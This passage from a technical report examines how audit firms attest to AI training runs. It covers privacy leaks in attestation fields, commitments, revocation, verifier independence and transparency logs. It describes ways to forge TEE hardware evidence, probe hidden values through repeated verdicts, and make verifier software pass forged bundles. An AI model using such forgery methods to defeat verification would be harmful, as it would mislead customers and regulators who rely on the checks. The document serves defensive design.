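| attester_advisory_ids | Intel security advisories that apply to the server | Attackers |
| Dataset and code digests | Which files the developer used, if the reader has copies | Competitors and copyright holders |

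*Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026) points out that an attacker can use a list of firmware and software versions to choose which known flaws to try. A change in a machine's boot counter could confirm that an attack had worked. The developer can reduce this risk by patching its servers after the run.

Commercial secrets usually last longer. NVIDIA returns one overall token and a separate token for each device, so anyone who gets the full set can count the GPUs. A competitor could also compare identifiers from two runs to see how many new servers the developer had bought in between. The dataset digests may be the most sensitive claims, because a publisher could use them years later to prove that the developer had trained on its files.

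Ounsworth and colleagues sort sensitive claims into information about people, device identifiers, combinations of details that identify a device, and information about its make and model. Dataset digests do not clearly fit any of these categories, and their draft lets devices freely release whatever falls outside them. The draft also allows new categories, so a developer that adopts the scheme should add one for training inputs.

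Hiding the evidence achieves little if the result repeats the same details. Ounsworth and colleagues therefore advise verifiers to report something like "baseline satisfied" and how recent the result is, instead of listing component versions. A VSA is already close to this.

### What outsiders can infer from the fields

The list of input attestations is the most revealing field. Suppose each eight-GPU server writes its own provenance document and the firm lists them all. If the list for one segment of the run has 512 entries, an outsider can multiply by eight to get 4,096 GPUs. If 20 servers restart and each writes a second document, the list grows to 532. Lists from several segments would show roughly how often the hardware fails.

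SLSA does not allow a partial list, so the firm cannot hide the size of the cluster by listing only 50 documents. The addresses in the list can also reveal information to people without permission to open the files. An address containing a city, a server number and a date would show where and when the developer trained the model. SLSA recommends addresses but does not require them, so the firm can omit them or use random strings.

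| Field | What an outsider might infer | Less revealing choice | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| subject | Model size, from the number of files | One digest for an archive of all the files | Has to keep the archive |
| resourceUri | Name of an unreleased model | A neutral address | None, if the developer says what to expect |
| timeVerified | When training ended | The date without the hour | Very little |
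| verifier.version | Known bugs in the appraisal software | Omit it | Cannot tell whether a bug affected the verdict |
| dependencyLevels | Number of datasets and libraries | Omit it | Does not learn of weak dependencies |
| policy | Limits on the hidden values | Publish the rules but not the lists | Cannot inspect the lists |

The number of files matters only when the developer keeps the weights secret. If the developer's software splits checkpoints into 5-gigabyte files, 28 files probably hold about 140 gigabytes, the size of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

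If the firm rounds the time of verification, it should round down. A verdict from the afternoon of 3 March will then be dated midnight that morning, so a customer may wrongly think it came before a flaw announced at noon and ask an unnecessary question. Rounding up would be worse, because a customer could wrongly think that the verifier had considered the flaw when the verdict came before the announcement.

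Dependency counts reveal more when outsiders compare releases. If the firm counts datasets as dependencies, and the total rises from 212 to 213 just after the developer signs a contract with a newspaper, outsiders can guess that the new dataset came from the newspaper.

A detailed policy also narrows down what the hidden values could be. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attacker who knows which values the relying party accepts may be able to infer a claim's value. If the list of approved recorders has only one entry, anyone who knows the list can tell from a pass which recorder the developer ran. This is a good reason to keep the lists confidential.

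### Digests as commitments

When the firm signs a digest of the evidence, it commits to that evidence without showing it to anyone. A commitment has to be binding, meaning that the firm cannot find different evidence with the same digest, and hiding, meaning that outsiders cannot work out the evidence from the digest. SHA-256 is binding for any file, but it hides a file only if outsiders cannot guess the contents, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the digest.

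OpenWallet Foundation Labs, an open-source group that develops software for digital credentials, gives the example of a hidden age between 18 and 100. An attacker can find the age by hashing all 83 possibilities.

The digest of the approved dataset list in the audit firm's policy could have the same weakness. Suppose the list contains some of 40 well-known public datasets in alphabetical order. There are 2⁴⁰ possible lists, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer hashing a billion per second could try them all in about 18 minutes.

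The usual defence is a salt, a random value *r* that the signer hashes together with the message *m*:

*c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*)

An attacker who guesses *m* still cannot compute *c* without *r*. IETF's *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a standard for signed documents whose holders can reveal only part of the contents, recommends a salt of at least 128 random bits and requires a new one for each claim. The audit firm could put a salt on the first line of the dataset list and share the file only with people entitled to read it.

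Signed hardware reports do not need a salt. Someone who guessed every measurement in a GPU's report would still need the chip's private key to produce the signature, so they could not compute the digest of the signed report. The nonce also makes the report harder to guess, but only for people who do not know it.

Provenance needs more care because, in the design adapted from Kettle, the provenance document has no signature of its own. If it describes public datasets, known code and ordinary settings, an outsider might reconstruct it and confirm the guess. Including the digests of the GPU reports in the document prevents this, because outsiders cannot predict those digests.

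NVIDIA already uses digests in a similar way. Its overall token contains the verdict and a digest of the detailed claims, so a developer can show the token and withhold the details.

A salt does not help once someone leaks the evidence itself. If a former employee published the hardware reports, anyone could match them to the digest in the summary, and the developer could not plausibly call them fake.

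### One digest for all the evidence

The firm can hide the number of reports by committing to them with a single digest. The example summary does this with the digest of an index that lists every report. But if the firm later has to show one report to a regulator, the regulator needs the whole 106-megabyte index to confirm that it lists that report, and can then count all the reports.

A Merkle tree avoids this because the firm publishes only the root, the single digest at the top of the tree. To link one report to the root, the regulator needs 22 other digests, which take up 704 bytes. The regulator can still infer from the 22 digests that there are between 2.1 and 4.2 million reports, so the firm may want to pad the tree with random digests to a standard size.

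A single digest may not satisfy SLSA's rule that the list must cover every attestation and give a digest of each. A Merkle root arguably covers all the attestations, but it is not the digest of any one of them. This objection is weaker for raw chip reports than for 512 provenance documents, because raw chip reports are not attestations in SLSA's sense.

The firm can avoid the problem by omitting the input list and putting the root in an added field, which SLSA permits if the field's name is a URI. Most customers' software will ignore the field, which is harmless here because the root matters only if someone later questions the verdict. Alternatively, one service could check all the servers' records and sign a single result, and another could apply the policy to that result alone. The final summary's input list would then be complete with one entry, but customers would have to trust both services.

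### Repeated verdicts

A competitor that sees a single passing verdict learns only that the run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But the firm can apply new policies to the stored evidence, and a competitor that chooses the thresholds can use the verdicts to find the hidden number of operations.

Suppose the competitor poses as a customer and knows only that the run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. Each time, it asks for a threshold at the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale.

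| Threshold | Verdict | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | PASSED | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ |
| 3.2 × 10²⁴ | FAILED | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ |
| 5.6 × 10²⁴ | FAILED | 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ |
| 7.5 × 10²⁴ | PASSED | 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 7.5 × 10²⁴ |

Each verdict halves the range, so *k* verdicts narrow it by a factor of 2ᵏ. After four, the competitor can divide the total by 6 × 70 billion and conclude that the developer trained on 13 to 18 trillion tokens. Ten verdicts would narrow the total to a range of about half a percent. The developer could refuse to show the failures, but if it agreed to a test and then produced no summary, the competitor would probably assume the model had failed.

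The same method works for datasets. A customer could submit the approved list with one newspaper's archive removed. If the model passed the original list and failed the new one, the customer would know that the developer had used the archive.

This attack depends on choosing each threshold after seeing the previous verdict. If the firm fixes *k* thresholds in advance, they divide the range into only *k* + 1 parts. The firm should offer a few widely spaced thresholds, such as 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and ask the developer before adding another. It should also keep a single count of verdicts across all customers, because customers could pool their results.

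### When a summary is too bare

A developer worried about these leaks might ask for a summary that includes as little as the format allows. It would still be valid if the firm left out the time, the tool versions and the inputs, and named its policy without a digest.

Suppose a newspaper reports nine months later that the training data included stolen emails. The firm might have evidence that clears the developer, but outsiders could not tell whether the firm had examined it at the time or which version of its policy the firm had applied. If the developer and the firm had deleted their records, nobody could re-examine the evidence.

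Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, discuss a related problem. When one company's AI agent acts on another company's systems, the second company has to judge what happened from records that the first one controls. They argue that the second company needs a way to check and challenge those records that still works after a failure or dispute. They propose a design but do not test it, though their argument applies equally well to a training summary.

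A policy digest, a date and a padded Merkle root reveal almost nothing about the developer's methods, so secrecy is a poor reason to leave them out of a summary. They also let an auditor confirm later that it has the original policy and evidence, if someone has kept both.

### Revealing only some claims

The customer and the regulator may need different facts about the same run. With selective disclosure, the firm can sign all of them once and let the developer decide which to show each reader. The IETF standard works as follows:

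1. For each claim, the firm chooses a salt and hashes it together with the claim's name and value.
2. The firm signs a document that contains the digests, then gives the developer the document and all the salts, names and values.
3. The developer sends the reader the signed document, along with the salts, names and values of the claims it wants to reveal.
4. The reader hashes what it received and looks for the results in the signed document.

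The firm could include the number of GPUs, the token count, the total computation and the driver version in the summary. The developer might show the regulator the token count and total computation, and show the customer only that the driver was up to date. The firm would have to include "driver up to date" as a separate claim, because otherwise the developer would need a zero-knowledge proof to show this without revealing the version number.

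Readers can still count the digests, so the IETF recommends adding decoy digests when the number of claims is itself revealing. Ounsworth and colleagues warn that the issuer's name and the timestamp can also reveal hidden claims. Two readers can tell they have the same signed document, but that hardly matters if the model's digest is already public.

A more serious risk is that the developer will hide whatever is unfavourable. If "final week missing" were an optional claim, the developer would leave it out. The IETF forbids issuers from letting information be hidden if readers need it to judge whether the document is valid. For a training run, the firm should likewise ensure that the verdict, the policy and any gaps in the evidence cannot be hidden.

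The VSA format does not support selective disclosure. If the firm replaced a value under verifiedLevels with a digest, customers' software would not find the string it checks for. The firm could instead give everyone an ordinary VSA with a few broad verdicts, and give the regulator a separate document in which individual claims can be hidden.

The developer would still have to trust the regulator with whatever it revealed. The IETF notes that anyone who has such a document can forward it to a third party, unless that party requires proof that the sender is the rightful holder. A journalist who received the token count from a regulator would have no reason to ask for that proof, and the firm's signature would show that the figure was genuine.

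## Forged evidence and verdicts that go out of date

An honest audit firm can follow its policy exactly and still sign a false summary if the developer has forged the hardware reports. A forgery made with a genuine chip's key has a valid signature and an approved measurement, so the firm's software will accept it. The customer then has a summary that passes every check, but the customer has no reports to re-examine. Even if the reports are genuine, researchers may later find that someone could have forged them, and the summary will not reflect that discovery.

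### Attacks on the chips that sign the evidence

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers that use DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker needs equipment that costs under $1,000 and physical access to the server. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Some were attestation keys, which a processor uses to sign its evidence. These came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

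The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU Confidential Computing and run AI workloads without any TEE protection. Because only the processor's signature links a GPU's report to the training software, a developer with a stolen processor key could present authentic GPU reports alongside a false account of what the GPUs computed.

The chip makers did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, NVIDIA acknowledged the issue and was reportedly preparing a statement.

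A newer attack is cheaper and harder to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with $159 of parts that an attacker can install in minutes during a single visit, after which the rest of the attack happens in software. On Intel TDX, the researchers could start their own virtual machine, run any program in it, and get the processor to sign a report with a trusted machine's measurement. This forgery works even in TDX's stronger, optional memory protection mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow the memory down, whereas this device runs at full speed. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key, so a list of stolen keys would not expose the forgery.

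Three other attacks from 2026 forge AMD reports without physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that one, Fabricked, worked every time. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second, disclosed in September. In the third, which is the most awkward for a verifier, Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone with that secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so a report from a Milan machine that claims the latest patches doesn't prove that the machine has them.

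Chip makers sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a physical attack on its security processor, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists a platform information bit for the fix. Memory attacks like TEE.fail are harder to fix because that requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for such a fix is not realistic as of 2026.

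### When the developer owns the machines

A cloud provider has little to gain from attacking its own servers, and its guards keep strangers out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric access control and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, and presents these as the only protections that stop an attacker from getting the attestation keys in 15 minutes.

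A developer that owns its cluster employs the guards, can open any server and controls the host software. It also benefits if the audit firm believes a false report. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways for an attacker to reach a server, but the developer needs none of these because it already has physical access.

The systems that produce training and build evidence do not account for a developer who physically attacks the machine. *PAL*M* aims to stop a malicious model provider from generating false evidence, but it assumes away physical attacks such as placing devices on the memory bus and swapping GPUs. Arko and Asad also exclude invasive attacks by whoever hosts the hardware, arguing that these require possession of the running machine and specialised equipment. But the developer already has the machine, and the equipment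 now costs less than a good keyboard and monitor.

How much evidence the developer has to forge depends on what it wants to hide. If it wants to train the 70-billion-parameter model on stolen emails, one compromised server out of 512 could be enough. That server could report the digests of approved data while training on the emails, and the other servers would accept its gradients because its evidence looks correct. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, each server handles about 29 billion, more than enough to include the emails.

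Hiding computation takes more work. To pass off a 24-trillion-token run as one of 15 trillion, the developer would have to hide three-eighths of the tokens. It would need false counts from at least 192 servers, and from more if a server reporting no tokens would arouse suspicion.

### Guarding the machines

An inspector could open a random sample of servers. If the developer had put devices in 192 of them, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one. If it had tampered with only one server, the chance of finding it would be about 10%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check on the compute figure but a poor check on the data.

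Inspection also has to happen at the right time, because a thief who has copied a key can remove the equipment and leave nothing to find. Elod, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, points out that someone could have stolen a second-hand processor's key months or years before the processor was installed. Sakurai suggests that an organisation reset such keys when it deploys a machine, using facilities such as Intel's SGX Factory Reset. For a training run, an inspector would want to watch the reset, seal the servers, and keep them under observation until the run ended. An inspector who arrives six months later can learn very little about what was inside the servers during the run.

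Another approach is to prove who manages each machine. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the hardware evidence. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *Mind the Gap* proposes combining the chip maker's root of trust with one from the data-centre operator.

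These schemes stop an attacker from passing off a server in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. They depend on the organisation named in the certificate being trustworthy, so a certificate that the developer signs for its own cluster adds almost no assurance. They would help if the developer rented its machines from a cloud provider with no stake in the result.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes for comparison, fits a developer-owned cluster better. Several independent organisations keep a shared registry of processors and their locations. Members may visit a machine, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai rightly considers this costly, but the audit firm would be paying for a judgement that the developer doesn't control. The registry would still only establish where a processor is, so someone would have to guard the location.

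### A fact about March and a verdict from April

Most hardware attestation describes a machine's present state, whereas a training summary describes past events. If the developer trained a model on approved data in March, that will still be true in ten years, but the strength of the evidence for it can change.

Suppose the developer trains a successor model in March, and the audit firm signs a passing summary on 12 April. On 20 October, researchers disclose a flaw in the cluster's processor firmware that would have let the machines' owner forge reports. The chip maker releases a patch the same day.

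A cloud customer can install the patch, request new evidence and carry on. The developer can patch its servers too, but evidence collected in October would only show the state of the servers in October. The patch doesn't make the March reports any less doubtful, and the only way to replace them is to train the model again.

The summary still has a valid signature, the right digest and the result PASSED, because the SLSA format has no field for an expiry date or a withdrawal. Even the time of verification is optional. The draft result format by Kostal and colleagues includes an expiry time and the revocation status of the GPU's certificates.

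If the audit firm added its own expiry field, older programs would ignore it and accept a summary that newer ones would reject as expired. SLSA's guidance for provenance advises against this kind of field, because ignoring an extra field should not turn a refusal into an approval.

### Who can tell which summaries are affected

| Party | What it can work out in October | What it must have kept |
|---|---|---|
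| Chip maker | Which products and firmware versions have the flaw | Old reference values and certificates, so that others can recheck old reports |
| Audit firm | Which of its summaries depend on affected machines | The hardware reports and a list of its summaries |
| Developer | Which of its servers ran the firmware | A second copy of the reports |
| Customer or regulator | Whether the summary is older than the disclosure, if it has a date | The summary, the policy, and a record of where the model is in use |

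This situation is realistic. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) announced high-severity flaws in some versions of the TDX module, the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines, and said it was releasing updates. A firm that had appraised a TDX training run that spring would have needed to check which module version each server had used.

To do this, the firm needs the version numbers in the original evidence. A stored verdict of "up to date" is not enough, since it reflects only what the chip maker knew in April. The firm has little reason to delete the evidence to save space. If each report and its certificates took up 10 kilobytes, the 3.3 million reports from a 60-day run would fill about 33 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the size of the checkpoint. If the firm has lost its copy, it can use the developer's, as long as the summary contains a digest to check it against.

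That digest also helps detect backdated reports. A flaw disclosed in October might let someone forge a report that month that appears to come from March. If the firm committed to all the reports in its April summary, and a public log confirms the summary's date, a report forged later will not match the digest. The firm then only has to consider who could have exploited the flaw by April. Someone may have been able to, because attacks exist before the public hears of them. Cybersecurity Help says researchers privately reported TEE.fail to Intel in April 2025, six months before publication.

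If the records show that every server ran unaffected firmware, the firm can issue a new summary with a new date. If they show affected firmware and the flaw allowed forgery, the firm can no longer tell whether the reports are genuine. It should withdraw its verdict, though this doesn't mean the developer cheated. The VSA format is poorly suited to this case because it allows only PASSED or FAILED. If the firm signs a FAILED summary under a revised policy, the policy should explain that unsound hardware is one possible reason for that result.

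### Keeping verdicts current

A new FAILED summary does not cancel the one from April. The developer can keep showing the April file to customers, who have no reason to look for another.

Customers can protect themselves by refusing any summary that is undated or older than a limit they choose. The firm then has to recheck its records against new security advisories and reissue its summaries regularly. With a 90-day limit, the firm might reissue the April summary on 11 July and again on 9 October. After the disclosure on 20 October, customers would keep accepting the latest summary until 7 January, 79 days later. With a seven-day limit, they would stop accepting it within a week of the disclosure.

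The firm can reissue summaries often without much work if it keeps an index of processor generations and firmware versions, because it then doesn't have to appraise 3.3 million reports again each week. But customers cannot tell a real recheck from a new date on an old verdict, so the policy should describe what the firm does before it signs again. A short time limit also makes customers depend on the firm staying in business. If it closed, all its summaries would lapse within a week, including those for models with sound evidence.

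A revocation list works faster. The firm publishes a signed list of the summaries it has withdrawn, and customers check it before they deploy a model and at intervals afterwards. The policy document is a good place for the list's address, since every summary has to identify its policy. The list also needs a date, because otherwise a developer could give customers a copy from before the withdrawal. Checking the list should add little delay. In Sakurai's tests of a similar list for machines, the check added less than a millisecond.

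Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) faced the same choice for Intel's ownership statements in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. Their format has no built-in way to revoke statements, so they require start and end dates. They set no maximum validity period, and Intel's software uses five years by default, which would be far too long for a training summary. Their advice to tie renewal to the chip maker's security updates is more useful. The audit firm could reissue its summaries after each relevant advisory and add any it can no longer support to the revocation list.

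### Naming the hardware in the policy

Customers could do part of this work themselves if the policy named the permitted processor generations and the minimum firmware versions. When a chip maker announced a flaw, customers could compare the announcement with the policy without waiting for the firm. They would sometimes worry unnecessarily, because a cluster may have run newer firmware than the minimum. Such a policy would reveal a little about the developer's hardware, but far less than the reports would.

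The firm can enforce a patch level when the evidence includes it. For example, AMD says that a confidential virtual machine can use its attestation report to confirm the fix for one flaw in how AMD processors load low-level code. The Milan attack shows that the policy also needs to check the processor generation, because an attacker who has the root secret can forge a report's values, including the firmware version. The firm should refuse Milan machines at any patch level when the party under examination owns them.

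A policy cannot avoid physical attacks by excluding every vulnerable processor family. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work only with TDX or SEV processors, and TEE.fail extracted keys from both, so the developer would have few, if any, machines left on which to produce the evidence. The policy therefore has to cover the building as well as the chips, with rules on who may open a server during the run, who watches, and how long they keep the records.

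## The trust placed in the verifier and ways to reduce it

SLSA warns that a VSA gives no protection against a compromised verifier, and its only advice on this is that consumers should consider carefully which verifiers they trust. In the training case, the audit firm is the only outsider that has seen the 3.3 million hardware reports behind the summary, so the customer and the regulator need other reasons to believe the sixth premise, that the verifier is honest, competent and uncompromised.

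### How a summary moves trust

| What the relying party depends on | With the raw evidence | With a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chips and correct reference values | Yes | Yes |
| Whoever guarded the servers during training | Yes | Yes |
| Appraisal software | Its own choice | The verifier's choice |
| Judgement about gaps and odd results | Its own | The verifier's |
| The verifier's honesty | No | Yes |
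| The security of the verifier's signing key | No | Yes |
| Evidence for a second look | In its own files | Only if the verifier or developer kept it |

With a summary, the customer stores the audit firm's public key and no longer needs keys from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The truth of the summary still depends on those companies' chips, but the customer now lets the firm choose which chips and firmware to accept.

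The developer has to trust the firm too, because the firm receives the developer's secrets: the cluster size, the dataset digests and perhaps the training code. If the developer shared raw evidence instead, it would have to trust every customer and regulator with those secrets. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may share sensitive evidence with other authorised parties under its own policy, so the developer's contract should name those parties.

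This creates a conflict over who the verifier should be. The developer wants a firm that will protect its interests, and the customer wants one that the developer cannot influence.

### Who chooses and pays the firm

If the developer chooses the verification firm, pays its fees and can replace it next year, the firm has a reason to overlook problems. Li and Xia observe that one organisation can hold several roles in a chain of evidence, but that combining them changes how much independence a relying party gets. Google is the extreme case because it acts as its own verifier. A nominally separate firm with only three large clients may not be much more independent.

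A regulator or an industry body could instead choose the firm for each model and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. The fee should be the same for a pass and a fail. The firm also shouldn't help the developer build the system that collects the evidence, since it would later appraise its own work. US law has imposed similar rules on the auditors of public companies since 2002. An audit firm may not sell certain consulting services to a company it audits, and its lead partner has to give up the account after five years.

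These rules weaken the motive for a false pass, but they don't help anyone recognise one. There may also be few firms with the necessary skills, and their staff may hope to work for the developer one day.

### Auditing the firm's old verdicts

A second auditor can test the firm's honesty by appraising old evidence again. If the original summary contains a digest of the evidence, the firm cannot tidy up its records before the audit. Suppose a fraction *p* of the firm's summaries are false and the auditor checks *n* of them at random. The chance of missing every false one is approximately

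(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of the attestations are false, an auditor who checks 100 has about a 13% chance of missing every false one. Checking 149 would reduce that chance to 5%.

The firm may never issue that many training summaries. If it has issued 50 and one is false, an auditor who checks ten has a 20% chance of picking the false one. With so few summaries, it makes more sense to audit all of them and save work by sampling the reports behind each one.

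For example, suppose the firm passed the 70-billion-parameter model even though one of the 512 servers had debugging switched on throughout the run. A random sample of 300 reports would miss that server 56% of the time. A sample of one report from each server, 512 in total, would be certain to include it. The second auditor would see less than 0.02% of the reports, which limits the extra risk to the developer's secrets.

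The second auditor has to choose the sample after the firm has signed, and neither the firm nor the developer should influence the choice. Even then, the audit can only catch a firm that misjudged or ignored the evidence. If the developer forged reports that pass every test, the second auditor will not detect them either.

### Software that passes what it never checked

An honest firm can still issue a false pass if its software has bugs. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, describes a verifier he wrote for bundles of test results. Each bundle contains evidence files, their digests and a few headline numbers, which the verifier is supposed to recompute from the files.

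An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, audited the verifier and got it to accept a false bundle. He changed a headline number from 3 to 9,999, replaced the evidence file with the word "null", and listed the correct digest of the new file. The verifier had nothing to recompute, so it found no mismatch and passed the bundle.

Hill adopted D'Erme's fix and then found four more ways to deceive the corrected version:

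- Write the headline numbers as text. The verifier compared only numeric values, so it skipped them.
- Delete the instruction to recompute a number. The verifier then applied a much looser test.
- Capitalise the severity labels of failed tests. The verifier gave unfamiliar labels no weight, and a vulnerability score of 0.4545 fell to 0.
- Delete the stamps that tie the results to a particular test version. The verifier rejected incorrect stamps but ignored missing ones.

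Hill calls this kind of error a vacuous pass, in which the verifier reports success without examining what it claims to have examined. He points to a similar flaw in cosign, a widely used tool for signing software. In 2022, its developers disclosed that cosign could confirm the presence of a particular type of attestation when the artifact had only a valid attestation of another type.

The audit firm's software could make the same mistake. Edition 4 of its policy has a rule that begins "for each GPU in the segment". If the developer submits a segment with an empty list of GPUs, a simple program will find no GPU that breaks the rule and treat the rule as satisfied. Under the policy, a run with missing reports also fails, but the program can detect a missing report only if it is given the expected number. That number has to come from an independent source, such as an inspector's inventory of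 the servers.

#### Testing whether the verifier can refuse

Hill then measured how well his tests covered the verifier's rejection of bad input. He removed the statements that record a reason for rejection, one at a time, and reran the tests each time. If every test still passed, no test depended on that statement.

| Version of the verifier | Rejection statements tested | Removals the tests caught | Share |
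|---|---|---|---|
| After D'Erme's fix | 112 | 37 | 33% |
| After fixes for Hill's four forgeries | 119 | 39 | 33% |
| After Hill added tests for the uncovered rejections | 119 | 112 | 94% |
| Later version | 143 | 143 | 100% |

Fixing the four known bugs left the share almost unchanged, because the fixes added seven rejection statements and the tests covered only two of them. Writing a test for each uncovered rejection did change the share.

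Hill's results suggest that a regulator who tested the audit firm by sending it a small set of forged evidence would cover little of the software. His 16 sample forgeries, used without the other tests, caught only 10 of the 112 removals.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the verifier is sound, because the method cannot detect a missing check. D'Erme later used a link to a file outside the bundle to deceive the version that scored 100%. Hill's measuring tool had also reported a false 100% earlier. Two tests were failing before he removed anything, so the tool counted every removal as caught.

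Hill measured only one verifier, which he wrote himself and which handles test results rather than chip reports, so the 33% does not predict how an audit firm's software would score. But the full set of 143 removals took less than six minutes on an Apple M4 computer, so customers could reasonably ask the firm to run the same removals on its own software and publish the result.

### Stolen keys and the DigiNotar precedent

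Anyone who can use the audit firm's signing key can issue a pass for any checkpoint, and the customer's seven checks will all succeed. The firm can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar kept its keys in such modules, but in 2011 intruders still used the keys to issue fraudulent certificates.

As a certificate authority, DigiNotar signed certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Like a verifier, it issued verdicts that strangers accepted without seeing the evidence. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the security company Fox-IT's investigation of the breach at DigiNotar.

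| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder gets into DigiNotar's web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network with the signing servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificate |
| 19 July | A routine test finds certificates that don't match DigiNotar's records, and DigiNotar revokes the ones it knows about |
| 4 August | Large-scale interception of Google traffic in Iran begins |
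| 28 August | A Gmail user posts a browser warning on a public forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the false Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The investigators identified 531 false certificates and 298,140 internet addresses affected by the interception. Staff activated keys with smartcards, and while a key was active, an intruder who controlled the signing server could use it without copying it out of the security module.

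DigiNotar kept its logs on the servers that the intruder controlled. Investigators found signs of tampering, so they could not treat the absence of suspicious entries as evidence that nothing had happened. The audit firm therefore needs a record of its signatures that someone who controls its systems cannot alter.

Revocation also failed at first, because DigiNotar could revoke only the certificates it had discovered, and its status service reported any unknown certificate as valid. On 1 September the service switched to a list of known good certificates, which invalidated all the unknown ones at once. A revocation list for summaries has the same weakness, because the firm cannot withdraw a forged summary that it doesn't know exists.

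Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, even a genuine one, because a false certificate could look the same in the details that mattered for verification. Likewise, if a thief used the audit firm's key, every developer with one of the firm's summaries could lose the benefit of it, including those whose evidence was sound.

#### Publishing every summary

The Gmail user received a warning because Chrome made an extra check on Google's own certificates. A public log gives everyone a similar check. For training summaries, it could work as follows:

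1. The audit firm sends each summary to a log run by another organisation.
2. The log operator adds it to a Merkle tree, signs the new root and returns a proof that the tree includes the summary. In a log with a million entries, the proof needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes.
3. The developer gives customers the summary and the proof.
4. Customers reject any summary without a valid proof.
5. The firm compares the log with its own records every day and investigates any entry it doesn't recognise.

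A thief would have to publish a forged summary in the log before customers would accept it. In DigiNotar's case, 49 days passed between the first false certificate and the public warning. A firm that checked the log daily could discover a forgery within a day, unless the thief had also altered the firm's internal records. Anyone who acted on the forged summary in the first few hours would still be at risk, so customers might wait a few days before relying on a new summary.

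Website certificates now work in a similar way. Under Certificate Transparency, which grew out of the DigiNotar breach, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack proof of submission.

A log also makes it harder for the firm to tell different people different things. Suppose the firm gives a customer a PASSED summary and privately gives the regulator a FAILED one for the same checkpoint and policy. If the customer and regulator both insist on logged summaries, either can search for the checkpoint's digest and find the contradiction. The log operator might try to hide this by showing them different versions of the log. To prevent that, independent witnesses can sign each new root after confirming that the new version of the log only appends entries to the old one.

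Publishing FAILED summaries might reveal more than the developer wants, since a competitor could use them to narrow down hidden values. The firm could instead log a salted digest of each one and give the regulator the full text. Either way, the log records only what the firm signed, so a false verdict that it signed deliberately will look like any other entry.

### Requiring two verifiers to agree

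Customers could require passing summaries from two firms. A dishonest firm would then need an accomplice to get a false result accepted, and a thief would need both firms' signing keys. Requiring agreement also reduces the risk of error, but less so if the firms' mistakes have the same causes.

Suppose each firm wrongly passes 1% of the models that should fail. If their errors are independent, both firms will pass 0.01% of those models (1% × 1%). If instead half of each firm's errors come from a shared cause, that cause alone will lead both firms to pass 0.5% of them.

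| Firms that must agree | Wrong passes if errors are independent | Wrong passes with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.5025% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

With the shared cause, a second firm only halves the error rate, and a third adds almost nothing.

Shared causes of error are likely in the training case. Both firms would compare GPU reports with reference values from NVIDIA, and a mistake in those values would mislead them both. Intel depends on these values even when it uses its local GPU verifier. Both firms might also use the same open-source library to read the reports, or apply a policy with the same omission. Forged hardware evidence could also mislead both firms, because they would receive the same forgeries.

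The firms can avoid some shared causes by using different software. The open-source verifiers Trustee and Veraison, for example, have separate code for checking AMD's reports. This duplication is useful to a customer who wants two independent opinions, although Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, regard it as duplicated effort, which is reasonable from an engineer's point of view.

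Disagreements can also be informative. D'Erme found that Hill's verifier gave opposite verdicts on the same files when it ran on computers with different default text encodings. If two firms disagree about a model, they should find out why before either issues a pass. They also need to agree in advance who will settle the matter if they can't.

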